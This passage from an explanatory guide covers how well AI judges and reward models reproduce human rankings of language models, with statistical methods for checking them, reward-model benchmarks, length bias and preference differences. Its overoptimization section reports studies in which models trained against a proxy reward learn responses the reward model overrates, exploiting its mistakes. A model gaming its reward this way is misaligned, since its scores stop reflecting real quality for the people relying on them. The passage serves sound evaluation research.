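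They then calculated tau using only pairs of models whose Arena ratings were within a chosen distance of each other. As they reduced the distance, tau fell sharply for almost every automatic ranking. With GPT-4o as the judge and Alpaca Eval's prompts, it fell by about 0.25 for models around 40 points apart, so roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. At a 40-point gap, the higher-rated model is expected to win nearly 56% of the time, and Arena's leading models are much closer than that. The study's judges are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges, but close models are harder to rank with any evaluator that makes errors.

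A developer should therefore report the correlation for the leading models separately. It is safer to include every model in either the automatic top five or the raters' top five, because the automatic list leaves out models that the evaluator underrated, and the raters' list leaves out models that the evaluator overrated.

The result also applies only to the procedure the developer tested. On Alpaca Eval's prompts, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with Arena's when it chose the better of two responses, but only 0.66 when it used a five-point preference scale. On Arena Hard's prompts, the change made little difference (0.94 and 0.92). If a developer changes the judge's prompt, the verdicts it can choose from or the test questions after human votes have confirmed the ranking, the confirmation may no longer hold.

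The source of the reference ranking also matters. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking by reward models that stand in for human preferences, and weights benchmark questions so that the total scores reproduce this ranking. On models with at least 70 billion parameters, the reweighted scores had a correlation of 0.71 with one reward model's ranking for helpfulness, but the same method reached only 0.33 with another's. These correlations are useful for studying the method, but they can't show that the scores match what people prefer.

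### Pairs that people can't separate

When two models are nearly equal, the order in the human ranking may be due to chance. Suppose the votes put a pair in its true order with probability $h$, the automatic ranking does so with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The chance that they agree is

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If $h$ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for any $a$, so the pair adds only noise and pulls tau towards zero. Five models make ten pairs. If raters can't tell the models apart in four of them, even a perfect automatic ranking will agree with the votes on only about eight pairs, for an expected tau of 0.6.

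Gao and colleagues left out pairs whose Arena ratings had overlapping 95% confidence intervals. A less cautious rule is to leave out only pairs whose confidence interval for the difference in ratings includes zero.

Weighting the pairs avoids a sharp cut-off. One reasonable weight is $2h-1$, which is 0 when either order is equally likely and 1 when the order is certain. If two scores are 5 points apart and the difference has a standard error of 5 points, $h$ is roughly 0.84 and the weight is 0.68. With the same standard error, a difference of 1 point gets a weight of only 0.16.

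The developer must choose the pairs or weights using only the human votes, not the automatic ranking. The report should state how many pairs remain. If people could separate only 15 of 45 pairs, a tau of 1 on those 15 is good evidence that the automatic ranking correctly orders pairs with large gaps, but it provides no evidence about the other 30.

The developer can estimate how well any automatic score could match the human scores by dividing the raters into two random halves and calculating scores separately from each. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of $2 \times 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75$ for the full set. Even automatic scores that exactly matched every model's true strength would then have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, with the human scores. More votes would raise that limit.

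### How human disagreement limits agreement with a judge

More votes don't remove disagreement about individual responses. If 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time.

A good judge can agree with human raters more often than two raters agree with each other, although many studies treat the rate between raters as the highest a judge could reach. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the first response. Two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the response most raters prefer agrees with a random rater with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. If $p$ is about 0.82 in every comparison, two raters agree 70% of the time and the ideal judge agrees with a rater 82% of the time.

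The limit is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the comparisons. Suppose raters are unanimous on 40% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. Two raters still agree 70% of the time, but the ideal judge now agrees with a rater at most 70% of the time. Any other mix with 70% agreement between raters puts the limit between 70% and 82%. The developer needs several votes on the same comparisons to find the actual limit.

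### Small human checks of AI judges

Researchers who rely on an AI judge often check it by having a few people judge a small sample. Two papers from 2026 show what conclusions such checks can support.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, studied whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared each safety-trained model with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and GPT-5-mini judged which response was more helpful. Three volunteers, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, each judged about 100 of the same pairs. Cohen's kappa between GPT-5-mini and the volunteer was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese. When neither called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

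This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts resembled those of the three volunteers. But with only one volunteer per language, we can't tell how much native speakers agree with each other. The check also left out Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the other three languages in the study. With 100 comparisons, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.13 if chance agreement is around 40%, so the small differences between the languages could easily be due to chance.

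Yoon and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the disagreement is confined to ties. The judge and the volunteers still chose opposite winners in 7% to 12% of the decisive cases. If most of those errors favoured the same model, they could change its win rate by several percentage points, and kappa doesn't show whether they did.

A judge can agree closely with people and still pick the wrong winner. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 52 of 100 comparisons. The judge agrees with them on 90, and in the other ten it picks B where people picked A. Agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80, but the judge gives A only 42 wins, so it ranks B first. A judge can also match the overall win rate while often disagreeing with people on individual comparisons. If people prefer A in 60 comparisons and the judge makes 20 errors in each direction, agreement is 60% and kappa is 0.17, but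 the judge still gives A 60 wins.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked a ranking more directly in *Chronologic*. Their benchmark tests how well language models can write like people from particular settings between 1831 and 1930. For the hardest questions, an AI judge compares a model's answer with passages from the period and with weaker answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into a score. Six readers then compared 90 pairs of answers, two readers to a pair. They agreed with the scores 68.9% of the time and with each other 66.7%.

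Those figures would probably be higher for an ordinary sample, because the researchers included extra pairs with similar scores. By the calculation above, 66.7% agreement between readers puts the limit for an ideal judge between 67% and 79%, so the scores' agreement with readers may be close to that limit or about ten points below it. The sample also has only 90 pairs, so the true rate of agreement between readers could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 76%.

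Underwood and colleagues estimate that each 10-point difference between two models' scores on writing tasks adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model. The 95% interval excludes an even split only when the gap is at least 11 points. The benchmark's five best models on these tasks score between 60.9 and 71.7, a range of 10.8 points. The readers' judgements therefore support ranking these models above much weaker ones, but do not support the order within the top five.

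Agreement on individual pairs is also an unreliable way to choose a judge for ranking models. Gao and colleagues ranked judges by how often they matched people's choices, then again by how well each judge's combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of models. The two rankings differed substantially, even though the prompts, models and human votes were the same. A developer who wants to confirm a ranking of models therefore has to compare it with the human ranking.

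### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

For a developer who does want to know whether a judge's individual verdicts are good enough, there is a formal test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask at least three people to judge the same kind of items as the AI judge, and recommend between 50 and 100 items. The procedure has four steps:

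1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the left-out rater.
2. Count how often the judge did at least as well as the left-out rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. Items on which they did equally well count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects the lower cost of the judge.
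4. Repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and let the judge pass if it wins against at least half the raters.

For left-out rater $j$ and $n$ items, the test statistic is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d_j$ is the rater's rate minus the judge's rate and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the differences between items. The judge wins if $t_j$ is far enough below zero. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to replace.

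The choice of allowance can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose that over 100 comparisons the judge matches the remaining raters better than the left-out rater does 12 times, worse 20 times and equally well 68 times. The judge does at least as well as the rater in 80% of comparisons, and the rater does at least as well as the judge in 88%, so $\bar d_j$ is 0.08. With the allowance for experts, $t_j$ is about −2.1 and the p-value is about 0.018. If the results are the same for all three raters, the judge passes even after the correction. The judge fails with the allowance for crowdworkers, which gives a p-value of about 0.36. A judge can therefore pass even if it does worse than each of the people it would replace, so a developer should justify the allowance before seeing the data.

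None of the six judges passed the test on MT-Bench, the only one of the study's ten datasets in which people compared conversations with two models. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time and did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items, but it didn't win against any of the three experts. Those experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The test is hard to pass when raters disagree, because it is unclear whose verdict is closer to the rest of the group.

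The procedure needs each rater to judge enough items for a separate test, and public arenas rarely have such data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a version that doesn't require records of who cast which vote, though each item still needs at least three human votes. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human votes each, replaces one of the three with the judge's vote, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The judge passes if disagreement grows by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples.

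Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, though some of that increase may come from having several tries. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 9 judge-and-prompt combinations were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports the test for tasks that have a right answer, which comparisons of two responses often lack.

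Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because even a judge that answers at random can pass. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance, human agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of preferences between text responses, but only 0.12 on one set of generated images, 0.04 on generated videos and 0.01 on generated speech. When a random verdict replaces one of three human verdicts, only one of the three pairs still compares two humans, so agreement drops to about a third of its original value. The test allows a drop equal to 10% of the human disagreement, which is larger than this drop once human agreement is below about 0.13. In simulations, random judges started to pass when human agreement was just below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

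Neither test accounts for which model wrote each response. A judge could match people on most items, and so pass, but still favour one finalist often enough to rank it first. Passing justifies using the judge's verdicts in place of a rater's, but the ranking needs a separate check.

### Correcting the automatic result with human votes

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a large automatic sample with a small human one. It measures the judge's average error on comparisons that people have also judged and corrects the automatic result by that amount. If the judge compares two models on $N$ prompts, and both people and the judge compare them on $n$ other prompts, the estimated human win rate is

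$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict on a comparison and $y$ is the human vote. Both are 1 if model A wins, 0 if it loses and 0.5 for a tie. The first term is the automatic win rate, and the second is the average of $y - f$ over the comparisons that have both a verdict and a vote.

Suppose an AI judge prefers A to B on 56% of 10,000 prompts. On 500 more prompts, people prefer A 51% of the time and the judge prefers A 57% of the time. The correction is 51 − 57 = −6 percentage points, so A's estimated human win rate is 56 − 6 = 50%.

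If the judge and the voters disagreed on 50 of the 500 shared comparisons, the interval is:

| Method | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 56% | 55.0–57.0% |
| People alone, 500 votes | 51% | 46.6–55.4% |
| Judge corrected by people | 50% | 47.1–52.9% |

A would have been the clear winner on the judge's verdicts alone. After the correction, the evidence doesn't favour either model. Combining the judge's verdicts with the 500 human votes the developer paid for gives an estimate about as precise as 1,150 human votes would give alone.

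The saving depends on how often the judge agrees with people. When two models are closely matched, the simple formula beats the human votes alone only if agreement is above about 75%, which is more than many pairs of human raters achieve. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to a weaker judge:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\big)$$

$\bar y$ is the human win rate, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the automatic win rates on the large and the shared samples. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. If the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.4, and the developer needs about 16% fewer votes for the same precision.

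The method corrects a consistent bias towards one model, which kappa can't detect. But the shared prompts must be a random sample from the same source as the large set, and people must compare the same responses as the judge. A developer who sends people only the comparisons that were difficult for the judge will get the wrong correction, unless the calculation weights them to account for that selection. Each pair of models also needs its own correction, because a judge that overrates A against B by 6 points may not overrate A against C at all.

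### Ranks with their uncertainty

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues extended this approach to whole rankings in *Prediction-powered ranking of large language models* (2024). Their method estimates how often each model would beat a randomly chosen rival in human votes, using a few human comparisons to correct many automatic ones. It then gives each model a rank-set, which contains every rank consistent with the corrected data. With enough data, the rank-sets contain all the models' true ranks at once with a probability the developer chooses, such as 95%.

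Suppose the corrected results show that A is better than C but don't separate B from either of them. The rank-sets are then {1, 2} for A, {1, 2, 3} for B and {2, 3} for C. These sets are consistent with an automatic ranking of A, B, C, but also with B, A, C. The data confirm A as the winner only if its rank-set is {1}. If the set doesn't contain 1, they show that another model is better.

Rank-sets cover all the ranks together, so a developer can use them to make a claim about the complete order. Arena's possible ranks look similar but come from each model's separate confidence interval.

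### Deciding what the votes have shown

To be confirmed, the automatic winner has to beat every rival, but a single better rival is enough to overturn it. With the usual 95% intervals and four rivals that are as good as the winner, the chance that at least one appears significantly better by luck can be as high as 10%. The developer therefore has to correct for the number of rivals before overturning the winner.

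The same votes can leave the winner undecided and still show that the automatic judge is too inaccurate. In the example with 500 shared comparisons, A's corrected win rate could be anywhere from 47.1% to 52.9%, so we can't tell whether people prefer A or B. But the interval for the human-minus-automatic difference runs from −8.7 to −3.3 percentage points. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 2 points, the votes would show that the judge is not accurate enough for this pair.

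In the table below, the margin is the largest error in an automatic win rate that the developer will accept, as decided before the vote. To check a claim about the order of the shortlist, the developer applies the rules for the winner to each neighbouring pair.

| Outcome | Automatic winner | Automatic evaluator | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | It leads every other finalist, and each interval lies above zero. | For every pair tested, the interval for its error lies within the margin. | Choose the winner if it also passes separate safety and accuracy tests. Use the evaluator again on similar models, with a new human sample each time. |
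| Overturned | At least one finalist is significantly better after correction for the number of rivals. | For at least one pair, the interval lies entirely outside the margin, after correction for the number of pairs. | Rank the finalists by the human votes. Find the cause of the evaluator's error before using it for another screen, and consider testing some of the models it rejected. |
| Unresolved | It has not beaten every finalist, and none is significantly better. | At least one interval crosses the edge of the margin, and none lies entirely outside it. | Collect a planned number of new votes if the remaining gap would matter. Otherwise report a tie and choose by cost, speed or separate tests. |

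## Why reward models and people rank models differently

An automatic evaluator can disagree with a third of people's votes and still put models in the right order, as long as its errors don't favour particular models. If they do, it can get the order badly wrong even when it agrees with more of the votes. A developer whose human votes contradict an automatic ranking therefore needs to find out which models the evaluator overrated, and why.

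### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, investigated which measurements of a reward model predict how well it will work in training. They built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 Arena votes and a set of problems with checkable answers. They then trained nine language models, each with a different reward model, and had Arena users compare the resulting models.

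All nine models started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers sampled 16 responses from it for each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response was labeled preferred, and a response from a random place in the ranking was labeled rejected. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. The prompts, responses and training method were the same every time, so apart from chance, any difference between the trained models came from the reward models.

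Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models, the original Llama and two other Llama models.

| Reward model used in training | Arena score of the trained model | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
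| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

The last two columns come from the benchmark's 16,038 votes, which compare 20 established models. Agreement is the share of non-tied votes on which the reward model picked the same response as the voter. Correlation is the Spearman correlation between the reward model's and the voters' rankings of the 20 models.

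The best trained model scored 38 points above the original Llama, equivalent to a win rate of 55.4%. Four of the nine trained models scored 2 to 6 points below the original. Each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, so the votes show neither a gain nor any harm from these four reward models. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine reward models, was one of the four.

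Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements would have predicted these scores. The best predictor was how often a reward model agreed with individual human votes. How closely its ranking of models matched the human ranking predicted almost nothing. Scores on RewardBench, until then the main benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the results. RewardBench gives a reward model a better and a worse response to each of 2,985 prompts and counts how often it scores the better one higher.

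These results come from only nine reward models, one starting model and one training method, as the researchers acknowledge. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the Arena results, but with nine data points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried dozens of combinations of measurements and prompt categories, and the best of many tries tends to look better than it is. The negative result for RewardBench needs similar caution because the researchers chose popular reward models that did well on it, which covered only the top of its range.

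The two measurements in the table may have given such different predictions because DPO training and model ranking require different kinds of accuracy. DPO learns from pairs of responses that one model wrote to the same prompt, so the reward model has to tell similar responses apart. Ranking whole models only requires the average over many prompts to be right. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the same work, suggests that accuracy on pairs may matter more for training and rank correlation more for evaluation. In the most extreme case, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest agreement with single votes of all 29 evaluators in the study and produced one of the weakest trained models, yet it ranked the 20 existing models better than any of the other eight reward models. Success in training is therefore not a good reason to choose a scorer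 for screening.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users, and in most categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

The researchers tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it picked. They also used 17 reward models for training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For PPO, the benchmark helped only to identify poor reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the model in training.

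Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lines of development, or when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models brought little improvement. Malik and colleagues found that other benchmarks also predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model itself.

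They measured quality mostly with tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills, not with human votes, so we can't tell from their results whether people would prefer the trained models.

### How a 67% match can give the right order

Suppose people prefer model A to model B in a share $p$ of comparisons. An evaluator matches each vote with probability $q$, whichever model the person chose. It counts a win for A when the person chose A and it agrees, or when the person chose B and it disagrees, so A's measured win rate is

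$$\hat p = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives A's lead:

$$\hat p - \tfrac12 = (2q-1)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $q = 0.67$, the factor $2q-1$ is 0.34, so a true win rate of 60% for A becomes a measured rate of 53.4%. A's lead shrinks to about a third of its size, but A still comes out ahead, as it does for any $q$ above 0.5. Detecting the smaller lead takes about $1/0.34^2$, or 8.7, times as many comparisons as it would with human votes, which is usually practical when software does the judging. With enough comparisons, an evaluator that matches only two in three human votes can therefore produce a ranking that correlates above 0.9 with the human one.

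Now suppose the evaluator also favours one of the models, which adds a constant $b$ to A's measured win rate:

$$\hat p - \tfrac12 = (2q-1)\left(p - \tfrac12\right) + b$$

If model A is 10 points ahead of model B on Arena's scale, its true win rate against B is 51.4%. Random errors by the evaluator reduce A's margin above 50% from 1.4 percentage points to 0.48. A bias of half a percentage point towards B is enough to put B first, and running more prompts would make the wrong result look more certain. To reverse a true win rate of 60%, the bias would have to exceed 3.4 percentage points. An evaluator that correctly ranks models that are far apart can therefore still get the order of the leaders wrong.

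The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally accurate on every kind of prompt. If it isn't, the ranking can change even when the evaluator has no bias toward either model. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics, where people choose A 62% of the time and the evaluator matches 55% of votes. The other half are ordinary conversation, where people choose A 42% of the time and the evaluator matches 75% of votes. People prefer A overall, by 52% to 48%. The evaluator chooses A 51.2% of the time on mathematics and 46% on conversation, an average of 48.6%, so it ranks B first. It picks up little of A's advantage in mathematics because it matches people's votes there only slightly more often than chance.

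The formula also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes equally often whichever model the person chose. A second group of similar people wouldn't fit this assumption. They might match only 70% of the first group's votes, but on average they would give A the same win rate, with no shrinkage. A good evaluator may behave partly like this second group, so 0.34 is an illustration, not a constant to apply to real results. The figure of 8.7 also requires errors to be independent across prompts.

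Two evaluators from PPE show how much the kind of error matters. A scorer based only on length matched 59.8% of votes, more than the 56.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. But the length scorer's ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ranking, while Skywork's had 0.95. The length scorer's mistakes nearly all favour models that write long answers, so they don't cancel out.

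### A taste for length

Reward models learn from votes, so they also learn voters' preference for longer and more heavily formatted responses. If the raters share that preference, the two rankings can still agree, unless the reward model exaggerates it. The length scorer's 59.8% means Arena voters chose the longer response about 60% of the time. A reward model that picks the longer response 70% of the time will overrate wordy models.

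One sign that a reward model favors long responses more than people do is a drop in its agreement with them on comparisons that the shorter response won. In PPE, agreement on these comparisons was 55.8% for Athene-RM-70B, down from 66.6% overall, and 39.2% for Starling-RM-34B, down from 62.9%. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, it rose from 59.3% to 62.7%. Some drop is normal even for an evaluator with exactly the voters' taste, because the test selects votes that went against the usual preference for longer responses. A better test is to compare how often the evaluator and the voters pick the longer response on the same pairs.

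The usual remedy is to add length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression, as LMSYS did for human votes. The developer should adjust the automatic and human rankings in the same way, because removing the effect of length from only one could create a disagreement where none existed.

Evidence on AI judges suggests that adjusting for style often changes little. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) converted five benchmarks with known answers into open questions and asked a judge which of two answers was more likely to be correct. They then compared the judge's ranking of models with the ranking by accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. Correcting for style and for any preference for OpenAI's own models brought at most modest improvements.

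However, every question in the study had a right answer, so the judge could base its choices on more than style. The study also used accuracy, not human preference, as its reference. Style may matter much more for requests like a bedtime story, and the study doesn't show how well the correction would work there.

### Newer models and changing preferences

A reward model trained on last year's votes may misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, a new model might show its reasoning differently or use a layout that was rare in the training data. *RewardBench 2*'s finding about mismatched models and prompts suggests that such differences matter in training, though it doesn't measure their effect on rankings.

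To check whether a reward model is out of date, a developer can subtract each model's human score from its automatic score and plot the differences against release dates. If the differences grow for models released after the reward model's training data ends, it may be out of date. The differences could also grow because people's preferences have changed or because people now ask for different things. Collecting new votes on an old pair of models, with the same versions and prompts as before, helps to separate these explanations. If the new votes match the old ones, preferences have probably stayed the same, and the more likely cause is that newer models write responses unlike those in the training data.

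Voters' standards can rise without changing the order of the models, as Chen and colleagues' study of Arena's voters showed. A change in the mix of prompts is more likely to cause problems, especially if the evaluator is much less accurate on some subjects, as in the example with mathematics. Reporting results by type of prompt would reveal this, and reweighting the prompts to match current use would correct it without retraining.

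The remedy for the other two causes is to retrain on recent votes. For the same reason, Frick and colleagues designed the human part of their benchmark so that they could replace it with newer votes. AutoEval's results on newer models are encouraging, but that test covered only about three months, so it doesn't show how quickly a reward model goes out of date.

### Overoptimization

Early in training against a reward model, a higher score usually goes with better responses. Past some point, training leads to overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law in which the model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls.

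In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization without paying for human votes at every step. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimized language models against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

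They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where best-of-$n$ means choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, RL means reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The $\alpha$ term describes the early gain and the $\beta$ term the later loss. The researchers fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

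For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 when, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and $d$ is its square root, so choosing the best of 6 responses gives $d \approx 1$ and a gold score of about 0.75. The best of 150 gives $d \approx 2$ and the maximum gold score of 1. The best of 22,000 gives $d \approx 3$, and the gold score falls back to 0.75. The proxy would rank the three in order of $n$, with the best of 22,000 first, although its gold score is no better than that of the best of 6.

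Random error alone doesn't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score on average, so the order stays right on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that a falling gold score requires either a different kind of noise or some other failure, such as responses that exploit the proxy's mistakes.

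Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the peak gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point, had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

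DPO has no separate reward model, but it still suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by win rates that GPT-4 judged. Correcting for length during training did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse.

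Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much more data helps. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to Arena prompts. The attainable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the highest attainable gain by only about a quarter. Allowing $K$ to grow much beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimization, so a developer with little preference data should stop training earlier.

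All three studies used a model in place of people, so their curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's. A person might tire of a mannerism that the gold model scores highly, or be fooled by a trick that doesn't raise the gold model's score. PPE collected human votes on trained models, but it tested each reward model at only one amount of training, so we can't tell whether the four that brought no gain had helped earlier in training or had never helped.

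PPE's problems with checkable answers provide more direct evidence. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming tasks, many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew towards 32. This can happen when a reward model scores wrong programs above correct ones more than half the time. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for instance, picked the correct program in only 44% of pairs.

The clearest case with human grades is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation system whose training used metrics closely related to WMT's automatic ones. The grades show that WMT's metrics overrated the system compared with its rivals, but not whether the last stages of training made its translations worse.

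A developer can check for overoptimization by scoring successive versions of a model with two evaluators, the reward model used in training and one not used in training. If the reward model's scores keep rising while the other evaluator's level off, the developer should collect human votes on the versions around that point. The second evaluator needs different training data, because two reward models trained on the same votes may share the same mistakes. Meta used such an evaluator for Llama 2 and found that the two sets of scores did not diverge. Combining several reward models can also reduce overoptimization, according to work that Aouad and colleagues review, but WMT combined five metrics and still overrated a system tuned to two of them.

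### When people want different things

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, so it can't rank responses differently for different groups of people. If its training votes came from a different mix of people than the developer's raters, its ranking may differ from theirs even though neither contains a mistake. In the earlier example of younger and older voters, a reward model trained on the mostly young sample would predict a 57% win rate for model A, while the mostly older raters would give it 49.5%.

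*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, collected 25 independent human judgements for each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses the annotators disagreed about, even when the responses were of similar overall quality.

Differences in taste can show up as a reward model agreeing more with one group of raters than another. If the model matches 70% of younger people's votes and 60% of older people's, part of the mismatch probably comes from taste, though the older group may also be less consistent. Comparing each group's agreement with the model to the agreement among its own members helps separate the two explanations.

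A developer could try stating the user's preference in the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can use such information. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a safety workshop.

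The best of 24 reward models chose the suitable response in 70.0% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. When the task was to pick the suitable response from all four, the best result was 49.3%, against 25% for guessing. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often altered the result. The model with the highest accuracy on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

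Stating the preference therefore helps, but not reliably enough to replace votes from the intended users. The benchmark may also misrepresent the problem, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the data by hand but did not collect votes from people with these different tastes. Retraining or reweighting with votes from the target group is a more direct remedy, though it requires enough of those votes.

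### Repetition after the final answer

AI judges can also react to features that have little to do with the answer. Remeli and Hardt noticed that some models keep writing after their final answer, repeating the last sentence or even the whole question and answer. They call this "echo" and detected it in 65% of answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

One experiment tested whether repetition itself affected the verdict of a judge model, OpenAI's o3, by adding three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each of 500 pairs. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding the repetition to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. Adding it to the second answer raised the first answer's chance to 81%. When only one answer was right, repetition had no clear effect. The first answer's chance of winning was about 7 percentage points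 lower when it had the repetition than when the second answer did. The interval for this difference, from −21 to +6 points, includes zero but also allows for a substantial penalty.

In about 58% of the comparisons across the benchmarks, both answers were right or both were wrong, so repetition can affect many verdicts. Models that repeated themselves also tended to give more wrong answers, so marking them down usually favoured the more accurate model and improved the ranking by accuracy.

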